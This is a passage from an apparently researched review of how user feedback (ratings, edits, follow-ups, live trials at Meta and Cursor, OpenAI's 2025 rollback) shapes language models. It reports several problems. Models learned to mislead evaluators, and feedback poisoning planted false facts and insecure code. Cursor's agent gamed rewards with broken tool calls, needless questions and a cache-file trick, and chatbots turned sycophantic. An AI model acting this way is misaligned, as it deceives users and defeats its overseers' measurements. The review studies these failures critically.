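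A comparison run suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The researchers also tested a detection method based on a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but here it did little better than guessing.

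These results partly answer the objection to simulated users, because the people misled were real. Williams and colleagues argue that the problem should be worse with users, since a model can learn about the individual whose approval it is trained to win. However, users may be harder to mislead about their own questions than an evaluator who has only three minutes. The harm was also milder, since none of these models encouraged anyone to do something dangerous. The experiment shows most clearly that approval can rise when accuracy does not, so a company cannot assume that a new version with higher ratings is more accurate.

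### Planting false facts and insecure code

Some users may want to damage a model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user could plant false claims or insecure coding habits in a model just by sending prompts and voting on its replies. Once the model was trained on those votes, the effects appeared in its answers to other people's ordinary questions.

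The experiments used small open models, mostly Zephyr-7B. After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would have missed the problem.

The false facts were much less likely to appear when the model wrote its own answers, and did so only when the amount of malicious feedback was very large. Even when malicious feedback made up half of 10,000 training examples, only 16% of answers repeated the falsehood. By contrast, the model often wrote insecure code in open-ended programming tasks, where 60% of its solutions left out a standard security check. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than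 to override what it knows. This fits the mathematical models, in which selection makes existing outputs more common but cannot create new ones. The training method also mattered. With Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of responses, the false claims about the animal appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones.

In these tests, the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share, so even millions of honest votes might not outweigh a few malicious ones. One hundred malicious examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, produced the false financial claims in 73% of multiple-choice questions. In the earlier worked example, the share mattered because malicious and honest users voted on the same replies. Here, almost nobody else voted on the planted claim, so the honest votes did not contradict it.

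Collecting more ordinary feedback is therefore a weak defence. A company could instead limit how much any one account contributes, look for clusters of votes on the same unusual claim, and check each new version for false claims and insecure code before release. None of these measures is certain to work, since an attacker can use several accounts and testers cannot anticipate every falsehood. Cai and Li's proposed method for excluding careless raters may not help, because a malicious user can vote attentively on everything unrelated to the attack. Hillel and colleagues call for audits of user feedback and leave the design of defences to further research.

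### Evidence on newer models

All three groups trained models that are small by current standards, the largest with 27 billion parameters. More capable models could be better at recognising vulnerable users and writing persuasive text. Williams and colleagues also expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. Stronger safety training could instead make models less likely to learn manipulation, because their method relies on the model producing a somewhat harmful reply by chance, which users then reward. If a model almost never produces such a reply, there is little for training to reinforce.

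El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, study misalignment that emerges when models compete for audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on tests first published for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In its experiments, people in the US, the UK and India discussed public policy, finance and health with a model. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and how people's beliefs and decisions changed. A model that has learned to nudge users away from a booking might pass a toxicity test but fail a manipulation test like this one.

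Even so, a test of this kind could miss targeted manipulation if few participants are vulnerable or the model has no information about them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) deals with measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at users' vulnerabilities. To show that user feedback had caused such behaviour, a company would have to compare two versions of the model that differed only in whether their training included the feedback, because finding the behaviour in a finished model would not show its cause.

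## Training on users' edits and follow-up messages

Unlike a rating, an edit shows what was wrong with a reply. But even a correct edit can teach a model to make things up, if it adds information that was not in the model's input. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical encounters and estimated that over 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's input did not support.

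### The case for edits

A doctor who edits and signs a note is responsible for its mistakes, so they have a reason to correct it even if it sounds pleasant. Users also often find it easier to edit a draft than to explain what they want. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, attribute this to most users not being experts in writing prompts and perhaps not being aware of all their own preferences.

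Gao and colleagues tested how much an assistant can learn from edits without retraining. After each edit, a language model wrote a short description of the preference behind it, such as a liking for bullet points. When a similar document came up later, the assistant added that description to its prompt. GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences varied by type of document. Over 200 documents, the method reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Users of such a system could also read and correct the descriptions.

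An assistant can produce worse drafts if it applies what it learns from edits too widely. Another version of the assistant inferred a single general preference from all past edits. Its emails needed 14% less editing but its summaries needed 20% more, probably because a style that suits one type of document can be wrong for another. A company that retrains one model on everybody's edits has the same problem on a larger scale.

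### Imitation, preference and cost

Misra and colleagues compare three ways of retraining a model on edits: training it to imitate the edited text, training it to prefer that text to the draft, and treating the amount of editing as a penalty. Their theory assumes that users tend to improve the replies they edit and that, whatever the draft, a user has at least some probability γ of turning it into the best possible reply.

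Under these assumptions, the success of imitation depends on how thoroughly users edit:

distance from edited texts to the ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance from drafts to the ideal

The distance between two sources of text is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of replies. Editing removes at least 80% of this distance if γ is 0.8, but may remove as little as 10% if γ is 0.1. Collecting more edits of the same model's drafts won't reduce the distance that remains, so imitation fails when users fix only part of what is wrong.

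Repeating the cycle can bring drafts closer to the ideal. If the model learns to imitate the edits perfectly in each round and users then edit its new drafts, at most 35% of the original distance remains after ten rounds with γ at 0.1. This result is optimistic because it assumes that everyone's edits lead towards the same ideal and leaves out facts that only the user knows.

Partial edits do less harm in preference training, because the edited version only has to be better than the draft. The method fails when the logged pairs do not cover the kinds of reply the new model may produce, because the data then do not show whether those replies are good. In Misra and colleagues' experiments, models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before measuring results.

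To reduce the editing that drafts need, the company trains a second model to predict how much editing a draft will need, and uses this prediction in place of the reward model's score. This should work best when editing is easy to predict and the current model already writes some good replies. It fails when the predictions are wrong for unfamiliar drafts, which makes reward hacking possible. The theoretical version of the method guards against this by assuming the highest amount of editing that fits the data. That amount is impractical to compute, and Misra and colleagues did not test the method in experiments.

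They tested the other two methods on Gao and colleagues' tasks, with one language model writing the drafts and another editing them. "Thorough" users edited for all their preferences, while "partial" users edited for a random selection of them. All the trained models then wrote for thorough users. The table gives the number of word changes per word of the draft, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
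|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Several models, chosen during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training by imitation on partial edits barely improved summaries. Preference training worked well for emails, but with thorough edits it made summaries worse than no training did.

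The researchers combined the methods in two ways. They trained a single model for imitation and preference together. They also trained several models and tried them all on users, favouring whichever had needed the least editing so far, with a bonus for models rarely tried. In its worst setting, each combination needed about 0.16 more changes per word than the best method, compared with 0.58 for imitation and 0.87 for preference training. Combining methods therefore mainly protects a company against choosing the wrong one. The main trends held when a different language model simulated the user, but the simulated users edited for style and format, not to add facts that only they knew.

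### How a correct edit can teach a model to invent

Real users often add such facts. The sender of the delivery email, for example, corrected a date. If the right date was in a calendar the assistant could read, the edit showed that the assistant had made a mistake. If the date came from a phone call, no model could have produced it from its input. Jeong and colleagues call the edit grounded in the first case and ungrounded in the second.

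They studied notes that an AI scribe had drafted from consultations and clinicians had then edited. The encounters took place in the United States between 2023 and 2026 and covered more than 50 specialties. The researchers looked at the part of each note that contains the clinician's assessment and treatment plan. They split the changes into edits with a single purpose and used what they found to draw up three distinctions:

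| Question | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does the edit change medical content? | Clinical or non-clinical | Changing "antibiotics" to "vancomycin"; turning prose into bullet points |
| Does the model's input support it? | Grounded or ungrounded | Adding a diagnosis from earlier notes; adding a test result that is not in them |
| Would most clinicians make it? | Global or personal | Correcting a central fact; using a favourite abbreviation |

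Clinical edits include correcting errors, adding missing information, removing unnecessary detail, making wording more specific and changing how certain a statement sounds. The second question applies only to these edits.

A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing an ungrounded edit. One of the researchers checked 20 cases and confirmed 80% of them, which suggests that 45.6% of the notes (57% × 80%) contained one. Because so few cases were checked, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 32% to 54%. The estimate also leaves out any notes whose ungrounded edits the language model missed.

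An ungrounded edit can be accurate. For example, a patient's notes might mention kidney disease but no recent blood test, so the model's draft summary mentions no test either. The doctor has just heard from the laboratory that the patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is 1.8, and adds this to the summary. The edit improves the summary, but the training example now pairs notes that contain no result with a summary that contains one. Training the model to imitate it makes the model more likely to write "creatinine 1.8" when given similar notes.

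Thousands of similar examples will contain many different values. Because the notes do not show which value belongs to which patient, the model can learn only how often doctors add a result and which values are common. Suppose doctors add a result missing from the notes to 30% of such summaries, and a value drawn from past patients is right for a new patient one time in ten. A model that imitated the doctors perfectly would then put a false result in 27% of its summaries, however many such examples it was trained on.

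The other two methods have the same weakness. In preference training, the chosen version contains a result and the rejected draft does not. Counting changes may be even worse, because adding a missing eight-word sentence counts eight times as much as correcting an invented number. If the doctor overlooks the invented number, it isn't counted at all.

### Training on raw and filtered edits

Hospitals do not publish clinicians' edits, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly artificial dataset from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. They selected 5,821 hospital stays and had three small open models draft summaries from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the clinician's actual summary, first in content and then in style. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found all of them reasonable.

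The researchers trained each model to imitate the edited versions of its own drafts. They then repeated the training after GPT-5.5 had identified and undone the ungrounded edits. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B:

| Training data | Match with clinicians' medical terms (0–1) | Claims that the notes support | Accuracy rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.25 | 90% | 3.4 |
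| All edits | 0.38 | 75% | 1.9 |
| Half of the ungrounded edits removed | 0.37 | 81% | 2.4 |
| All identified ungrounded edits removed | 0.37 | 88% | 3.3 |

Training on all the edits made the summaries more similar to what clinicians write but much less faithful to the notes. Filtering the edits kept nearly all of the gain in similarity and undid most of the loss of faithfulness. Training on unfiltered edits also lowered the accuracy ratings of the other two models, from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma 3 4B. A company that measured only similarity to clinicians' summaries would have missed these losses.

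Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for ten hospital stays. They judged the summaries from models trained on raw edits to be less well grounded than the original models' summaries in eight cases, and those from models trained on grounded edits to be at least as well grounded as the originals in nine.

The percentages in the table understate how many unsupported claims remained, because the trained models wrote longer summaries. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before training, 280 after training on all edits and 220 after training on only the grounded ones. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, Qwen's summaries contained about six times as many unsupported claims after training on all edits as before training, and more than twice as many after training on only the grounded ones.

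When the researchers trained the models on the clinicians' own summaries, faithfulness to the notes fell for all three models on all three measures, so machine-written drafts were not the cause. Training on reference data written entirely by people can therefore lead a model to invent things if the writers knew facts missing from the model's input. Giving the model access to the laboratory's records would address the cause more directly than filtering.

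The benefit of filtering also depends on how accurate the filter is. GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians on whether an edit was grounded in 75–80% of cases, but on whether an edit was personal in only 13 of 25. Removing the edits classed as personal as well had mixed effects. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering, the trained models recovered less of their faithfulness. Some edits may also have seemed ungrounded only because MIMIC-III lacks notes that the clinicians had. These limitations make the size of the results less certain than their direction.

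### Learning from follow-up messages

People who use a chatbot often ask for changes instead of making them. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use these requests to work out which parts of a reply were at fault. They calculate the probability of each word in the reply twice, with and without the user's next message in the model's input:

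score of a word = log(probability with the next message) − log(probability without it)

Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. In one example from the paper, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for only yes or no. Suppose that, with the complaint in the input, the probability of adding anything after "YES" falls from 60% to 6%. The score for continuing is about −2.3, while "YES" scores close to zero. A thumbs-down would have penalised the whole reply. The method doesn't need a reward model or a rewritten reply.

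The researchers trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved on all five benchmark scores, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on a test of general chat but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. With a random sample of conversations, the larger model's gains shrank and its score on the difficult prompts fell by 0.6 points. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged replies instead cut its chat score from 37.9 to 18.9. Older models had written those replies, and users had often been dissatisfied with them.

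Changes of subject did little harm. When a user asked for an email and then for the answer to a multiplication problem, the scores for the email's words stayed close to zero, so training would have barely changed the model.

The method can also adapt a model to one person quickly. With a simulated user who liked short, casual replies, a judge model preferred the adapted model's replies more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the simulated user's taste reversed, the model soon adjusted to the new preference.

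Such speed helps a model match a style but could make sycophancy worse. Suppose a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken. If the model tends to give in, adding the complaint to its input lowers the probability of the correct words, and training then makes the model less likely to write them even when no one has complained. The effect would be strongest in models that already yield easily to pressure. None of the five benchmark scores measures this. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users' messages may reward evasive or misleading replies, and that their method alone does not separate harmless feedback from attempts at manipulation.

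### How noisy follow-up messages are

Estimates of how many follow-up messages contain feedback depend heavily on the definition. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat. The model labelled 82% as having no clear feedback, 17% as negative feedback and 1% as positive feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 first follow-ups. Their sample is small, and they count rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback.

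Users sometimes complain about replies that were right. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on 186,000 replies labelled according to users' reactions. They found about 572 complaints about justified refusals, or 0.3% of the data, and corrected the labels. Without this correction, their smaller reward model's score on a test of preferring to refuse sensitive requests fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its score for preferring to answer ordinary requests helpfully rose from 72% to 97%, so it had become biased against refusals in general.

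With the corrections in place, the larger reward model did about as well overall as reward models trained on conventional preference data, and better on a test with misleading differences in style. For the same amount of data, feedback from more users produced better reward models.

Praise can also be misleading feedback. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because users tend to praise a model for complying with an improper request. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, many of the praised replies were to users trying to talk the model out of its safety rules.

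A complaint may also add a requirement that was missing from the original request. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model answer requests that had led to complaints, once from scratch and once with the first reply and the complaint in its input. A reward model that saw the complaint preferred the second answer 48% of the time, but one that saw only the original request preferred it 19% of the time. The reward model's biases may explain part of this gap. But if complaints often add requirements, a model trained to meet them in its first reply has to guess what they are, much as it does after training on ungrounded edits. Liu and colleagues also found that training on the content of complaints improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

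### What an unedited reply means

A reply that the user left alone is harder to interpret than an edit or a complaint, because the user may have missed a mistake or decided it wasn't worth fixing. Even so, Misra and colleagues assign such a reply a cost of zero, and Gao and colleagues' assistant treats the lack of edits as confirmation that it inferred the right preference.

This ambiguity can make a worse model look better. Suppose that 20 of every 100 drafts are faulty, and that users correct ten of those and leave the other 90 drafts alone. Ten faulty drafts then stay in use. If a new model makes just as many mistakes but they are harder to spot, users might correct only four drafts. Edits would fall by 60%, while the number of faulty drafts in use would rise from ten to 16. Training that penalises edits would favour the new model. In a study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted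 more wrong answers after a model had trained on human approval, which shows that real people can miss mistakes in this way.

None of these researchers measured how often users of a real product knowingly leave a fault uncorrected. Gao and colleagues came closest, in a small test where three people edited summaries to fit a stated preference. The three left 60% of the assistant's summaries unchanged, and 76.7% of those from a version that had received the preference in advance. But they had been told to leave a summary alone if it fitted the preference, which is not a rule that busy users follow.

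A company could measure the problem by having experts review a random sample of unedited replies. It could also give more weight to an unchanged sentence in a document that the user edited elsewhere than to a document with no edits, since a user who edited part of a document has probably read the rest. Checking whether the text remains after later revisions would identify some text that users accepted in a hurry, but not mistakes that nobody notices.

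## Live tests on real users at Meta and Cursor

Companies that train on live feedback argue that any substitute for real users misrepresents them. Han and colleagues argue that because annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, a model trained on their judgements learns what researchers thought users would want. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues work on Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code for programmers. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, they argue that a developer can simulate the computer on which such an agent works almost exactly, but not the person directing it, and that a model playing that person adds errors of its own. Models can also detect that they are in a simulation. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models then try tricks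 to get a better reward.

Meta and Cursor each tested models trained on user feedback in A/B tests, live trials that compare how randomly assigned groups of users respond to different versions of a product. Both companies got more of the reactions they wanted, but they also found reward hacking, and they measured little that could show whether users were better off.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

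Han and colleagues chose heart reactions as their signal because people who left hearts tended to come back. New users of Meta AI whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of using the chatbot in the second week. For thumbs-up, the increase was 5%. The analysis adjusted for first-day use, but people who enjoy chatbots may both leave hearts and return, whatever the replies are like. People leave only about one heart per 1,000 messages, so even if the link were causal, the largest rise Meta achieved would increase the odds of return by only about 0.02%, assuming the share means hearts per message.

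In a first check of the reward model that predicts hearts, the researchers had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. All ten had already been through live trials. The reward model's average score for a version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that the version had produced in its trial. The researchers conclude that Meta can use the score to block releases that would earn fewer hearts.

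However, none of those ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the forecast may be too optimistic for a version trained to raise the score. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

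| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live trial | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable test requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model's scores had risen by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the hearts did, but the differences are within the margin of error. The smaller gain in hearts has a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user can leave many hearts. The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000.

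Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a helpfulness gap of 0.25 means that the reward model trained on annotators' choices predicts they would prefer the original version's reply to the most heart-seeking version's about 56% of the time. For the middle version, the figure is 52%. Safety violations rose by about 1.4 points in both versions. One likely cause is that the heart model penalises proper refusals. The researchers tried to remove this penalty by filtering the training data with a safety classifier, but that helped only marginally, so they relied on the separate safety reward to offset it.

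The most visible hack was closing with "Bye! Sending Love!" or a variant. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. When a user repeatedly typed gibberish, the version trained with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye every time. Both heart-trained versions also ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original.

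Farewells explain little of the gain, though. If "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, using it in two more replies out of every 100 adds only about 2% to the number of hearts. Most of the 28% must have come from something else, probably the tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but stayed about the same length. A developer who removed every unnecessary goodbye would therefore keep nearly all of the gain, along with any sycophancy that came with the warmer tone. The researchers did not measure sycophancy, but they found that the heart model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

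The researchers suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. That should stop the model from saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello. It would do less to prevent a warm reply that endorses a bad decision, if annotators would have rated that reply as helpful too.

### Two ways Composer avoided a bad score

Cursor's cycle is much faster, taking about five hours. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that each round trains Composer on billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, and that the company tests the update before releasing it. In a live trial with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages became 3.13% less common. The agent also responded about 10% faster, which may have pleased users regardless of the code's quality. Jackson and colleagues give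 no sample size, duration or margin of error for these figures.

*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two ways Cursor measures how well its agent works for users. The company checks what fraction of the agent's proposed changes is still in the user's code after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's next message, where moving on to another feature counts as a good sign and pasting in an error report as a bad one.

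The first hack exploited a rule about which examples to discard. Composer works by calling tools, for example to open a file, and a badly formed call fails. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of completing a hard task. An honest attempt then averages −0.6, so training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely and other responses more likely. Broken calls were never penalised, and Composer began to produce them on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures. In this example, a broken call then scores −1, which is worse than the average for an honest attempt.

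In the second hack, the model asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits the agent made, so a bad edit could lower its score, but asking a question instead could not. A risky edit with a 40% chance of success averages −0.2 on the same scale, while a question scores zero. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in Cursor's reward kept the incentive to ask even when the agent should have done the work. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

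Users may also want a model to hold back. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trained its autocomplete on whether programmers accepted or rejected its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores zero, so a suggestion is worth showing only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so the model mainly stopped showing suggestions that people would have rejected. This is an improvement for autocomplete, where users lose almost nothing when no suggestion appears, but an agent that does nothing leaves its task undone.

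An acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish a model that makes better suggestions from one that only makes fewer. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new autocomplete model and a 20% rise in accepted and retained characters. Only making fewer suggestions would tend to reduce the number of accepted and retained characters.

Meta's reward led its chatbot to ask fewer questions because people rarely reacted to questions with a heart, while Cursor's reward led its agent to ask more because asking carried no risk. Neither reward measured whether a question was necessary.

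### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit every step between a user's action and the final reward. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition.

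That condition assumes away the problem, since in a reward hack the model earns reward without doing what the user wants. Users also played only a small part in exposing the hacks in Cursor's own examples. Engineers discovered the clarifying questions by monitoring the rate of editing, which was not part of the reward. Users did run into the broken tool calls, but Cursor's data pipeline deleted the evidence.

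Cursor catches hacks in simulations the same way, so monitoring is not an advantage of live training. The main reinforcement learning for Composer 2 took place in simulated coding sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team saw the model start to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or use only the command line, and added rewards to correct this. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* describes cleverer hacks by the next model. In one task, the model recovered deleted code from a leftover cache file, and monitoring tools caught the hack.

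Meta's live trials support the argument better. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the company's character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested the eight versions released after the public launch in week-long live trials, and all but version 12 increased engagement. In 70.7% of comparisons, a reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's. That win rate was well above the usual 50–65%, yet the people who chatted with version 12 did so 2.9% less. The trial revealed a fault that the reward model's scores had not, and the team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

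The trial revealed the fault because it measured something other than the training score, and because users chatted less in response. Jain reports similar cases in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, where an automated grader marked an agent's output correct but it felt worse to the programmer using it. Cursor therefore looks for consistent movement across several measures.

After version 12, Nie and colleagues also decided against using predicted user reactions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. They had found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and not to give one after an early clarifying question, even when the question led to a good answer. They now use the predictions only to help choose which replies the next version should imitate.

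### Faults that users can and cannot see

A reward hack can work as a bug report only if users notice the fault and react in a way that the company records. Users who greeted Meta's model and got a goodbye could see that something was wrong, but 99.9% of messages receive no heart anyway, so a missing heart didn't distinguish an annoyed user from an indifferent one. Hearts went up while the fault spread, and the researchers found it by reading replies.

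Cursor's argument is strongest for programming, where broken code often fails within minutes with an error message and the user comes back to complain. A programmer who deletes an edit also leaves a record without having to rate anything.

Even in programming, many faults stay hidden. Code with a missing security check runs normally, so it can remain in a project for years and count as a success by Cursor's measure. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, programmers accepted more wrong programs after the model had been trained to pass simple tests. Checking again after longer intervals would catch faults that emerge with use, but not those that nobody notices.

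Emotional conversation is close to the opposite case. Meta's gains were largest there, with hearts rising most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. If a chatbot warmly agrees that a user should cut off a sister after an argument, no error message appears, and the user would give any heart long before seeing the consequences. In experiments, people rated flattering advice more highly but became less willing to repair a relationship, which suggests that such a heart can reward the very advice that does harm.

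A higher rate of heart reactions in these conversations does not show that the advice was bad. People who want comfort may be right to value a warmer reply, and role-play often involves no advice. But a rising reaction rate is weakest as evidence of quality in this kind of use, and Meta's published breakdown includes no other measure for these conversations.

### What a short trial leaves out

When a company trains on a user reaction and then counts the same reaction in a trial, a good result shows that the training worked, but not that the reaction was worth having. Meta trained on predicted heart reactions and then counted heart reactions. Cursor's outcomes are broader, but they are also drawn from what users do with edits and how they reply. OpenAI had the same problem with the sycophantic update it withdrew in April 2025, which it had released after favourable A/B results.

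Some recent trials measured outcomes further from the training signal. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the Chinese shopping site Taobao and learns from clicks. In a 30-day trial, orders attributed to the system rose by 10.3% and the share of users who returned within a week rose by 3.7%, so it did more than attract clicks. The extra orders benefit Taobao but may not benefit its customers.

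Other outcomes are more ambiguous. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), a trial on the Chinese platform RedNote gave each version 10% of the traffic to an AI search feature. Users of the preference-trained version were more willing to spend time reading its answers and reworded their searches less often. The researchers take this as a sign of satisfaction, but a convincing wrong answer would have the same effect.

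Collecting more reactions would not settle this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of user satisfaction. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) used data from over 15,000 users of a coding agent and combined their ratings with a model's predictions of satisfaction. This made confidence intervals 40% narrower than in a standard A/B test.

A separate test of sycophancy can reveal a problem that user preferences don't show. In November 2025, xAI gave early builds of its Grok 4.1 model to a growing share of users for two weeks. In blind comparisons on live traffic, users preferred them to the previous model 64.78% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also covers a sycophancy test, on which Gizmodo reports that the model's two modes scored 0.19 and 0.23, with lower being better. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into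 sycophancy* points out that this was a rise. User feedback may not have caused it, since xAI says it used other AI models to judge replies during training.

Short trials often lead to the same decisions as long ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change from good to bad over time. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 trials.

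The exceptions are worrying because they cluster in changes to the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality rules, including rules against clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and grown by three months. Flattery in a chatbot is plausibly like clickbait, in that people respond to it at once and may tire of it later. Nobody has published a trial long enough to check, and a week-long test like Meta's is too short to detect such a reversal.

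A reaction can also stop predicting whether users return once a company trains on it. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the platform then sends everyone a notification on the seventh day, more people are active that day, but their activity no longer predicts activity at 60 days as it did before. The link between hearts and returning users has the same weakness, because Meta measured it before training the chatbot to get more hearts.

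Trials that compare each version with the previous one are also poorly suited to detecting drift. Over the 15 versions that Nie and colleagues describe, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, or roughly one point per version. Some such changes may not reflect what users like. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so it could not favour them. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the prompts were past conversations full of emojis and the model copied their style.

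Cursor updates its model so often that a single version may not be in use long enough to be tested, so the company would have to test the retraining process instead. It could keep a random group of users on one fixed version for several months while everyone else received the updates. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. They explain that platforms run few of them because someone has to maintain the old version and, if the updates are better, the users in that group go without them.

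## Two failures OpenAI traced to its training signals

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI partly blamed a new reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A year later, it traced a different fault, a growing habit of mentioning goblins, to a reward for a playful style and to the reuse of model-written text as training data. Both explanations are OpenAI's accounts of its own mistakes, and it published no experiment that removed the suspected causes one at a time.

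### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Together with OpenAI's own account, their reporting gives this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier update, which staff call GG |
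| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the new update, which staff call HH |
| Friday 25 April | HH reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and, late that night, changes the standing instructions given to the model |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts returning users to GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account of what went wrong |

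Users immediately complained that ChatGPT showered them with unearned praise and told them they were geniuses. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI acknowledges that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it endorsed harmful and delusional statements too.

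### How several changes could add up

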